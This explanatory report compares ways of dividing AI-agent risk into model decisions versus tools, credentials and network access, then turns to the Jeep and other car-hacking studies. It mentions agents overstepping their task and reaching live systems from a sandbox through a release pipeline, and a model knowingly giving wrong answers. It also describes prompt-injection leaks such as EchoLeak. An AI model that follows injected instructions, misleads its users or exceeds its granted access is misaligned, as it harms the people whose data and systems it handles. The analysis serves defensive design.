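# Separating the risks of AI autonomy from the risks of integration and connectivity

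## What is the difference between an agent's decisions and its connections?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses a series of actions towards a goal set by a person, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer email, write and run code, search the web and file expenses. When an agent does harm, the cause may lie in the model's decisions or in the connections people gave the agent, which determine what mailboxes, passwords, databases and networks it can reach and which outsiders can reach it. Often the harm would not have happened without both. How well anyone can separate the two causes depends partly on evidence, but the first step is to identify the parts of the system.

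### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network that reads text or images and produces the next output. The scaffold, which many engineers now call the harness, is the software around the model that builds its input, reads its output and carries out the actions that the output specifies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools.

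A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a business traveller's expenses. Without tools, the company's model, Claude, can read a receipt but cannot file it. Many tools need credentials, meaning a password, a key or an access token (a string of characters that another system accepts as proof that the holder may act for a certain user). They may also need network paths, the routes by which the agent can reach other computers and they can reach it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Human approval is a point where the software stops and waits for a person to say yes.

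Sources divide an agent into parts differently. Anthropic counts four parts (model, harness, tools and environment) and puts the files, websites and systems that an agent can access under "environment". *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) reserves "environment" for the world that the agent encounters, and assigns the choice of sandbox, the scope of credentials and the approval gates to the harness. A badly chosen sandbox is therefore a fault of the environment in Anthropic's scheme but of the harness in Liu's, so two investigators could agree on every fact of an incident and still record different causes.

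### One action, from request to effect

Suppose a user types a request to send the March budget to a colleague, Priya. The scaffold assembles the model's input: standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, the user's request, and a list of tools with the details each one requires. This step involves no new decisions, but whoever wrote the scaffold already chose what goes into the input, which shapes everything that follows.

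The model reads all this and produces a request to search the address book and the documents folder. The scaffold runs the searches and returns the results as more text. The model then produces another request, which names the mail tool, Priya's address and a particular file. This request is the decision, or most of it, but the model does not send the file itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers; it emits a structured request, and other software runs the operation. For most tools that software belongs to the customer, but for a few, such as web search, the operation runs on Anthropic's own servers. Different companies can therefore run different operations within one task.

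The scaffold usually checks the model's request before anything is sent. Liu describes this layer of the harness as determining the conditions under which a proposed model action may become an external action. The scaffold may let the request through, block it or hold it for a person. If a rule lets it through, the software is applying a decision that somebody made when they configured the assistant. If the scaffold holds it, a person decides at that point. A model can also make the decision, inside what looks like part of the connection. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of answering them themselves, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

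The remaining steps are execution. The mail tool fetches the file, attaches it and presents the access token to the mail server. The server checks the token and delivers the message if the token is valid and the message is well formed. It has no access to the user's sentence or the model's reasoning. The scaffold returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

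### Autonomy, integration, connectivity and capability

Autonomy is how much the agent decides and does without a person approving each step. Integration means the tools, credentials and permissions that join the agent to other systems. Connectivity means the network paths to and from the agent. Integration and connectivity can vary separately, though people often confuse them. An agent on a machine with no network connection can hold the password to a database there (integration, no connectivity), and another agent can open any public web page but hold no accounts (plenty of connectivity, very little integration).

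Autonomy can also vary while the connections stay the same. Codex, for example, has two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network (network access is off by default). The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can turn off every approval prompt and leave the network closed, so that the agent acts freely inside one folder but can't reach anything beyond it. It is just as easy to set up an office assistant that has access to a mailbox, a calendar, a shared drive and the open internet but must get approval before every action.

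Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) also argue, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from what the agent can do and where it operates. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may keep asking its user for feedback.

That is mostly right, but a setting that requires approval does not guarantee that anybody is paying attention. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune the prompts out when a task needs dozens of approvals. Some of an agent's autonomy also comes from the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. So a pause can come from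 a rule in the scaffold, which applies whatever the model outputs as long as the code works, or from a trained tendency in the model, which may fail on an input unlike those in training.

Capability is what the model is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it, and is separate from both the agent's decisions and its connections. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still ask first. In the paper's scheme, capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation can sensibly grant, but the organisation may grant much less. It decides how much by judging whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, who is accountable, what safeguards exist and whether a person could undo the action. For example, a command to an industrial chemical process is harder to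 undo than a coding agent's change to a stored program.

Capability is harder to measure on its own than to define. Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test when researchers put it in a loop that let it revise its work, without changing the model itself. A published score for an "agent" therefore measures the model together with its scaffold, the software around it, and a low score may be due to the scaffold. A model that could write a perfect email but has no mail tool lacks integration rather than capability.

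### One harm, four routes

In an invented example, a firm gives its staff an email assistant that can read their mailboxes, open the firm's documents and send messages without approval. A confidential file then goes from an employee's account to an outsider. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The model may have misread the employee's request to send the file to Mike, a colleague, and chosen a Mike at another company. (Google's *Focus on Agents* lists an email to the wrong "Mike" among the accidental actions agents may take.) The outsider may have sent a hostile email containing text that the model followed as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A thief may have stolen the assistant's access token and used it to send the file with their own program, in which case the model never ran. Or the model may have named the right file and recipient, and a bug in the mail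 tool attached the wrong document.

Whether the firm had prepared for any of these depends on its threat model, a statement of what it wants to protect, from whom or what, and how harm could occur. Threat models leave things out, sometimes on purpose. NIST's notice sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in how systems check identity, and focuses on attacks against models and on harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. That scope is reasonable for a notice about what is new in agents, but a firm that used the same scope for its own threat model would have no plan for the attachment bug, and probably none for the stolen token.

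The hostile email and the stolen token are attacks, since somebody wanted to get the file out, while the misreading and the bug are errors. A failure rate that is tolerable for errors can be far too high for attacks, because attackers look for weak spots. If the model misreads one request in ten thousand, the firm can expect about one misdirected message per ten thousand requests. But if one hostile email in ten thousand succeeds, an attacker can send ten thousand, or study the one that worked.

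### The but-for test

To determine which factor caused the leak, lawyers would begin by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one factor had been different and the rest the same. This is called the but-for test. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes it in a model jury instruction for job discrimination cases, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. One event can have several but-for causes. If a driver runs a red light and hits another who turned without signalling, each driver's mistake may be a but-for cause of the crash, and neither has to be the main one.

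In the assistant's case, the file would have stayed in the firm if the model had picked the right Mike or ignored the hostile email. A different model would not have prevented the leak when the cause was the stolen token or the bug. By the same test, the connections were a cause in all four cases, but almost trivially, because a file cannot leave a firm without some way out. Blaming the connections is not very informative until somebody names one that the assistant could have done without, which might be the ability to send attachments to strangers or a token that opened the whole mailbox.

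The but-for test also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the model picks the confidential file by mistake, and the bug would have attached that file to the same message whatever the model had picked. The file would still leave if only one of the two faults were corrected, so neither is a but-for cause, which is absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold each of two wrongdoers liable when either one's act would have been enough, even though the but-for test clears them both. The courts also require a cause to be "proximate", to rule out factors that are too remote, but this requirement has no comparably clear definition.

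### Who repairs what

For all its faults, the test is a decent guide to what would have to change.

| Route to the leak | Attack or error | Would a better model have prevented it? | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | Error | Yes | Train the model to ask when a name is ambiguous; require approval for outside recipients | Model developer; the firm |
| Hostile email | Attack | Yes, if it ignored the instruction | Train the model to resist; filter what it reads; limit what it can send | Model developer; scaffold maker; the firm |
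| Stolen token | Attack | No | Cancel the token; make new ones open less and expire sooner | The firm's security staff; the mail provider |
| Attachment bug | Error | No | Correct and test the code | Maker of the mail tool |

A firm can't fix a stolen token by buying a better model. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say that one reason to sort causes into categories is that different categories point to corrective actions that different parties can take. The parties don't fully agree on who can correct what. Google names only "model consumers", the businesses that build on a model, as able to mitigate an agent's unintended actions, even when the fault is a mistake in the model's planning. Anthropic, which trains its models against such mistakes, argues that defence depends on choices by every party involved.

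A real leak can be harder to place in the table than an invented one. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the scaffold had failed to filter the email or stop the disclosure. They could not establish whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. These two faults may well need different training, but the evidence that could distinguish them, the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces, was not public.

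## How have researchers divided up the risks of AI agents?

Researchers have published several schemes for dividing up the risks of AI agents, but the schemes classify different things. Some sort the causes of an incident that has already happened. Others sort the ways a company can give an agent too much access, or the amount of work it lets the agent do alone. A single leaked file can therefore need three labels under one scheme and fit no category in another.

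### Causes and intentions

Ezell and colleagues, who analysed EchoLeak, took their approach from accident investigation. Aviation investigators use a scheme that traces an accident from an unsafe act back through the surrounding conditions and supervision to the organisation's practices. The version for agents has three kinds of factor.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold. Contextual factors vary by use and include the task, the tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's behaviour, which Ezell and colleagues sort into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Their example is a coding assistant adding card payments to a website. It might overlook a relevant piece of existing code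 (observation), or misunderstand what a subscription is and never write the code for repeat billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (action). They use "cognitive" to describe only visible behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind.

The three kinds of factor form a chain. The cognitive error results from the other two and comes just before the harm, so an investigator who records a cognitive error has not yet shown that the model was to blame.

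Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart. For example, a reward function, the scoring rule that developers use in training, is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best suggests a fix. Anyone trying to separate an agent's decisions from its connections faces a bigger difficulty, because the scheme's three main categories don't follow that division. The scaffold shares a category with the training data, while the tools share one with hostile web pages. In the EchoLeak case, the filter that should have stopped the email is a system factor and the assistant's access to the mailbox is a contextual one, although both belong to the software around the model. Analysts can still recover the distinction by using the more detailed subcategories.

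In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from intentions and describe four areas of risk. In misuse, the user tells the AI system to do something harmful that the developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. The paper is about harms severe enough to damage humanity, but the researchers say that the four areas apply to AI harms in general.

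A harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it, which is close to the but-for test in reverse. The distinction between misalignment and mistakes is harder to apply, because it depends on what the system knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training. EchoLeak looks like a mistake if Copilot failed to recognise that the hidden commands came from an outsider, and more like misalignment if it recognised this and complied anyway.

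### Too much access

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, starts from what the agent can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The entry names three root causes:

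- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job does not require. A tool chosen for reading documents may also be able to delete them.
- Excessive permissions means that the account behind the tool has too many rights in the other system. A tool that only reads a database may log in with an identity that can also change the records.
- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

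OWASP's example is a mailbox assistant much like the one in the invented firm, except that its only job is to summarise incoming mail. A hostile email tricks it into searching the inbox and forwarding sensitive information to the attacker. OWASP offers one fix for each of the three excesses: a tool that can only read mail, a read-only login, or a person who reviews every draft and presses "send". Any one of these would have stopped the leak, so all three excesses were causes by the but-for test, and the scheme gives no reason to call one of them the main cause.

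The firm's own assistant is a harder case because its job includes sending mail, so a read-only login would make it useless. Its agency may still be excessive in that it sends mail without approval, and perhaps in that it can write to people outside the firm, if staff rarely need it to. "Excessive" means more than the purpose requires, so two analysts have to agree on what the assistant is for before they can agree on which of its powers are excessive.

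The August 2026 edition keeps the same three causes and moves excessive agency from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Some engineers dislike the remedy of giving AI systems less agency. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told the security firm ReversingLabs that it also makes a system less able to find and close its own security gaps. He may be right about some systems, but he doesn't dispute the list of causes.

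OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper. The ten entries differ in kind. "Identity and privilege abuse" concerns access, "rogue agents" concerns behaviour such as concealment and self-directed action, and "cascading failures" concerns how harm spreads from one automated process to another. The list uses EchoLeak as its example of "agent goal hijack", but an analyst could also describe it as misuse of a legitimate tool. A single entry can also combine decisions with connections. According to TechRepublic's summary of the list, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse may result from an ambiguous prompt, too much privilege or poisoned input.

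*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) goes furthest in treating access as the source of risk. Goel, who works at Microsoft, defines an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment in which they run and P the agent's authority. In this model, risk arises when an agent has more authority than its task requires and exercises the excess through tool calls, especially when an outsider can influence its input.

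Much of this surplus is what security engineers call ambient authority, which the agent inherits from the machine it runs on rather than being granted for the task. For example, a cloud password may be available to every program on the machine. A sandbox does not always help. In one of Goel's scenarios, a sandboxed coding agent has permission to start the company's automated process for testing and releasing software. That process runs outside the sandbox with credentials for live systems, so the agent can use it to change things it cannot reach directly.

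Goel lists six overlapping categories of risk: tools that exceed the agent's purpose, leakage of inherited authority, secrets that escape indirectly (through error logs, for instance), lasting changes to stored data, prompt injection, and sequences of steps that are harmful only in combination. Goel tested four of these in a small experiment, giving an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and running it ten times in each scenario without safeguards. The agent went beyond its task in 40% of runs when it had a powerful tool it did not need, in 90% when a file contained injected instructions, and in every run of the scenarios involving inherited secrets and chained steps.

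These figures show that such failures happen easily, but ten runs of a scenario written to expose a weakness cannot establish how often they happen in ordinary use. The larger claim that many risks come from excess authority also follows partly from the method's assumptions. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that the underlying systems work as designed. With deliberate misbehavior by models and software bugs excluded, much of the remaining risk comes from excess authority. These assumptions are fine for an engineer deciding what access to grant, but they make the analysis weak evidence that access matters more than the model's decisions.

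### Autonomy as a separate setting

OWASP counts too much autonomy as one form of "excessive agency." Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They say that agency depends heavily on tools, and that agency and autonomy can be adjusted separately to govern agents. In their terms, OWASP's "excessive agency" can mean too much agency or too much autonomy.

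Their scheme has five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. To show that autonomy can vary independently, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. In the example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the others. As a consultant, the user comments on the work but may be unable to take direct control of it. The fourth role is approver, and the fifth is observer, who only monitors an agent that otherwise runs by itself.

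Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) distinguish levels of autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, and most evaluations of autonomy also rely on tests of capability. Google links autonomy to the complexity of the agent's plans. An agent that can draw up and carry out an elaborate plan but must ask before every step has low autonomy under Feng and colleagues' definition, but high autonomy under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's and Google's.

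*Measuring AI agent autonomy*, a 2025 paper, reports a pilot that rates agents by inspecting their code. This can reveal an approval rule in the scaffold, but not a trained tendency to stop and ask.

Treating autonomy as a choice is useful because it makes somebody responsible for it. But *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither Feng and colleagues nor the related literature systematically explains how engineers can adjust either dimension.

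### The email assistant under each scheme

The table applies the published definitions to the four ways in which the firm's confidential file could have reached an outsider.

| Scheme | Misread request | Hostile email | Stolen token | Attachment bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, contextual and cognitive factors | Cognitive error; contextual too, if the request was ambiguous | All three | Contextual at most | Contextual: a tool did not work as intended |
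| OWASP's excessive agency | Excessive autonomy; perhaps permissions | Excessive autonomy; perhaps permissions | No clear place, though excess permissions increase the loss | No clear place |
| OWASP's list for agents | Tool misuse | Agent goal hijack | Identity and privilege abuse, if the agent leaked the token | No clear place |
| DeepMind's four areas | Mistake | No clear place | No clear place | Mistake, if the tool counts as part of the AI system |
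| Autonomy and agency as separate settings | Autonomy | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Goel's inherited authority | Tools exceed purpose, if staff rarely write to outsiders | Prompt injection; perhaps excess authority | Indirect exposure of a secret, if the agent leaked the token | Excluded by assumption |

Even for the misread request, which looks like the simplest case, the schemes suggest that different people should act. Calling it a "mistake" or "cognitive error" suggests that the developer needs to improve the model. Calling it "excessive autonomy" suggests that the firm should have required approval for mail to outsiders. Both are true, and an analyst who used only one scheme could easily miss one of these problems.

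The hostile email, by contrast, fits too many descriptions. It falls under all three of Ezell and colleagues' categories, because the scaffold did not filter the message, the mailbox contained hostile text, and the model followed it. In OWASP's main list, the same leak could count as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information or excessive agency, which are the top three risks in the 2026 ranking. The leak doesn't fit well into any of DeepMind's four areas. Misuse involves a user with bad intentions, but the employee had none and the attacker was a third party. Calling the leak a mistake doesn't work well either, because Shah and colleagues describe mistakes as cases without an adversary. They warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so the poor fit doesn't contradict their scheme, but anyone using it to count incidents would need an extra rule.

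The table barely covers the stolen token because most of the schemes deal with what an agent does, and here the agent did nothing. Several of them still recommend the right fix, which is to limit what a token can open. A token that opened only one folder would have limited the thief just as it would have limited a fooled assistant.

Two entries in Google's map of agent risks come close to separating decisions from connections. "Rogue actions" are unintended actions by the agent, and "insecure integrated components" are weaknesses in the software connected to it. The wrong Mike fits the first, and the attachment bug fits the second. But Google says the two differ in how much functionality or agency the model has, so there is no sharp boundary between them.

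### Four tests of a good division

A way of dividing up risks is most useful if it covers every case, analysts who apply it to the same facts agree, each part suggests a way to fix the problem, and changing one part doesn't affect the others. A scheme can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

None of the broad schemes claims full coverage. Ezell and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, say their scheme is incomplete, and Goel covers only risks from the agent's architecture. OWASP has tried its categories on the largest body of cases. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents for the 2026 list and that its automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or about 14%, show a limit of the records more than of the list, because no scheme can classify an incident without enough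 detail. OWASP also based only a quarter of its ranking on the incident data and the rest on a vote of practitioners.

Agreement between analysts in classifying the same case is the test with the least evidence. Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for investigators, but they report no trial in which several people independently classified the same incidents. OWASP's comparison of votes with incident records tests whether practitioners worry about the failures that occur, not whether analysts agree. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not a categorization, so they would not necessarily expect two readers to choose the same area.

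A simple trial could have two analysts sort the same 100 incidents into three categories. Suppose they agree on 70, and each puts 60 incidents in the first category, 30 in the second and 10 in the third. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 46 (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If a scheme allows several labels per incident, the trial would have to measure agreement on each label separately. The analysts would probably disagree most about contributing factors that one of them considered too obvious to record.

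The schemes are much more useful for finding repairs, which is what most of them are for. Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that reduce them, OWASP attaches a repair to each kind of excess, and Goel's summary pairs every category with mitigations. But a fault in one part of the system can have a repair in another. For a model with misaligned goals, Shah and colleagues propose better training, but also a second line of defence in the model's connections. The developer treats the model as an untrusted insider and restricts and monitors its access. So when an engineer stops a leak by narrowing a permission, that does not prove the permission was the only fault.

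The last test, independence, matters most for separating autonomy from integration. Feng and colleagues come close to claiming independence when they treat autonomy as a separate design decision, but the settings can still affect one another. In their example, the consultant's agent stops to ask for help when it lacks a password for a website. If the user stores the password in advance, the agent no longer stops. The user has changed only the agent's integration, but the agent now does more without them. The release process in Goel's scenario is similar, since adding one tool also adds all the authority behind it.

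Researchers who study whole systems doubt that the risks stay separate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety and security emerge from the interaction of models, tools and data, and that dependencies between components can hide the root cause of a failure. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, adds that one workflow may combine components from several parties, which makes it harder to identify who controlled a decision. Both papers rely on experience and expert judgment, and neither measures how often these interactions matter.

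Even if a firm could change each setting without changing the others, the effects on risk would not add up. Suppose the email assistant handles 100,000 requests and picks a wrong outside recipient in one of every thousand, causing 100 leaks. If employees had to approve each message and caught 90% of the errors, there would be 10 leaks. If the firm instead blocked all mail to outsiders, there would be no leaks left for approval to prevent. Measured one at a time, the lack of approval accounts for 90% of the leaks and the open connection for 100%. These figures add up to 190%, so they cannot be shares of the risk.

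## What did the hacking of ordinary cars show about connectivity?

Ordinary cars come close to isolating the effect of connectivity. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers took control of cars' brakes, engines and eventually steering. The driver decided where these cars went, and their small computers carried out fixed instructions, with none of the open-ended choices an AI agent makes. Manufacturers were adding phone links, Bluetooth and internet services in roughly the same period, so the cars' connectivity changed a great deal while their decision-making changed fairly little. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers also gave software more control over steering and braking in those years, which mattered too.

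### The network inside a car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. One runs the anti-lock brakes, another measures the angle of the steering wheel, and another tightens the seatbelts. In *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2014), Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive and Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, compared many models and counted 19 units in a Dodge Viper and 98 in a Range Rover. The units exchange data over shared wiring, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN). This lets a car do useful things, such as turning up the radio as it speeds up.

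A unit on this network broadcasts short messages in a fixed format, and every other unit on the wire receives them. The format shows what a message is about, but basic CAN has no field that proves which unit sent it. A brake controller therefore can't verify whether a well-formed request to brake came from the collision-prevention computer or from something else on the wire.

That rested on an assumption that was sensible for most of the history of car electronics, when nobody could put a message on the wire without getting into the car. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) points out that anyone who got that close could also do serious damage by physical means.

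Many cars have several internal networks, joined by units called gateways or bridges that pass messages between them. The same research group at first assumed that manufacturers kept the networks apart for security, but industry experts told them that the reason was often bandwidth and ease of assembly.

### From inside the car to outside it

Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published the first of the main studies, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, in 2010. They connected equipment directly to the internal network of a complete car and could then change the speedometer display, kill the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did.

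Critics replied that an attacker who could plug into the car could just as well cut a brake line. Checkoway and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, accepted this criticism as justified, and set out to learn whether anyone could get in without touching the car. They used a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 control units. They found ways in through the CD player, through a device that mechanics plug into cars for servicing, through Bluetooth and through the car's built-in phone. Each gave them complete control of the car's systems, because any unit they took over could reach the others, if necessary by way of a bridge. In one test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart answered a single command sent over the internet. (For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.)

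In 2011 the researchers showed only that more people could reach the car's brakes and engine, which accepted commands as readily as they had in 2010. Checkoway and colleagues compare this to the history of the personal computer, where connecting machines to the internet exposed existing weaknesses that nobody could conveniently exploit before. By the but-for test, both the old weakness and the new connection are causes of an attack. A manufacturer watching its own cars would have noticed only the connection, because the weakness had been harmless for years.

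Almost all of the new flaws lay where code from one organisation met code from another. For example, the car's phone software came from a supplier as a finished component, and the researchers found the fault in the code that connected it to the rest of the car. The programmers who wrote that connecting code had apparently misunderstood the assumptions built into the component. Carmakers bought software by specification, much as they bought mechanical parts, and often had no access to the source code. Nobody was well placed to test the connections between components, although each supplier could test its own.

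The 2011 results did not end the argument about physical access, perhaps because the researchers named neither the car nor the details of their methods. In 2013 Miller and Valasek showed that they could jerk the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape, using laptops wired to the cars, as the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2015) recounted. Toyota answered that its focus was to "prevent hacking from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle". Miller and Valasek had assumed that somebody could get in remotely, since the academics had already done it, so they had studied what an attacker could do once inside. After Toyota's answer they decided to do both parts themselves, and first had to choose a car.

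### A survey that divided the problem into three

To choose one, Valasek and Miller treated a remote attack on a car's physical controls as a chain of three stages. The attacker has to take over a unit that receives signals from outside, such as the radio, then get messages from that unit to the ones that control steering, brakes or acceleration, and finally make one of those do something unsafe. For each stage they looked for something they could assess from technical documents, without buying the car:

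- For the way in, they listed every wireless entry point, from the tyre-pressure sensors to the phone connection.
- For the passage through the car, they drew the internal networks and marked where the outward-facing units sat in relation to the safety-critical ones.
- For the final effect, they listed the functions that let a computer act on the car physically, such as adaptive cruise control and automatic parking.

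This breakdown is closer to the division between connectivity and integration than most schemes for AI agents are. The entry points are a matter of connectivity, while the internal layout and, in large part, the physical functions are matters of integration. Entry points and internal layout can vary separately. According to the documents on the 2014 Toyota Prius, its phone unit was connected to the outside world but not to the car's internal network. In the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, the radio handled the phone connection and was also connected to both of the car's main networks.

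Valasek and Miller described 21 cars and rated 20 of them. The ratings in the selection below range from two minus signs (the feature helps an attacker least) to two plus signs (it helps an attacker most).

| Car | Entry points | Network layout | Physical functions | Place in the final lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 Jeep Cherokee | ++ | ++ | ++ | Most hackable |
| 2015 Cadillac Escalade | ++ | + | + | Second most hackable |
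| 2014 Infiniti Q50 | ++ | + | + | Third most hackable |
| 2014 Toyota Prius | + | + | ++ | Not listed |
| 2014 Honda Accord | − | + | + | Third least hackable |
| 2014 Audi A8 | ++ | −− | + | Second least hackable |
| 2014 Dodge Viper | ++ | − | −− | Least hackable |
| 2006 Ford Fusion | −− | −− | −− | Not listed |

Only the Jeep got the top mark in all three columns. The paper gives no formula for turning the marks into a ranking, and adding them up doesn't reproduce the paper's ranking. The Prius has as many plus signs as the Escalade and the Infiniti but appears on neither list. The 2006 Fusion has the lowest marks possible but isn't listed among the least hackable, presumably because the lists cover only recent cars.

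Adding the stages together would be wrong anyway, because the attack needs every one of them. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, a 20% chance of then reaching the brakes, and a 50% chance of making them do something dangerous. The chance of the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. Halving any one of the three halves the total, so the risk can't be divided into separate shares for each stage, just as it couldn't be for the email assistant's settings. One well-defended stage can therefore reduce the whole risk. The Audi had as many ways in as the Jeep, but its phone and internet units were on a separate network from the engine and brakes, which made the brakes harder to reach.

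Valasek and Miller's ratings counted features, not flaws, and they warned that the car with the worst rating might contain very secure code and the one with the best might be trivial to break into. They also deliberately left out some harms. Listening through a car's microphone requires taking over just one unit, and fooling a car's radar into detecting an obstacle may make it brake without the attacker taking over anything.

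### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015 Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, agreed to drive an unaltered Jeep Cherokee at 70 miles an hour while Miller and Valasek worked its controls from miles away over a phone connection. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes an account in which the two changed the air conditioning and the music and then disabled the transmission on the highway. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reported that they later shut down the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

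The car that the survey rated most hackable could be hacked remotely, which supports the survey, but less strongly than it may seem. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, explain that they chose the Jeep because of the survey and because they could afford it. They didn't put the same effort into an Audi A8 to see whether they would fail, and success with the Jeep alone can't show how well the survey ranks the other cars.

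The survey had given the Jeep's layout the worst possible rating because the radio was wired to both networks. When the researchers took over the radio's main computer, they still couldn't send messages to the rest of the car, because a separate chip inside the radio blocked them. The rating hadn't taken that chip into account. They got past it because it accepted new software without checking where the software came from. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, doubts that the two would have gone further than showing they could take over the radio if the chip had made that check. A wiring diagram shows which parts are connected, but not whether a part between them will block messages.

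The recall that followed was another test of the survey. It covered about 1.4 million cars with the same family of radios, including the 2013 to 2015 Dodge Viper, which Valasek and Miller had called the least hackable car. They had given the Viper the highest risk rating for entry points but ranked it low for overall hackability because it had almost no functions through which software could move the car. However, 12 of the 20 rated cars had the same entry-point rating, so that rating did little to identify the cars with the faulty radio. The survey did mention the relevant clue in passing, that the Jeep's Wi-Fi hotspot had open ports, where software accepts connections from outside.

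In October 2014 the researchers told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about the weak service behind one of those ports. In May 2015 they added that it could be reached through the phone network as well as over Wi-Fi. The flaw hadn't changed, but an attacker using Wi-Fi had to be near the car, while for one using the phone network the car could be anywhere in the United States.

### Why driver assistance mattered

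When Checkoway and colleagues wrote in 2011, steering was one of the last parts of a car that computers mostly didn't control. Two years later, Miller and Valasek could turn a steering wheel because newer cars had automatic parking and lane keeping, which require the steering controller to accept commands over the car's internal network.

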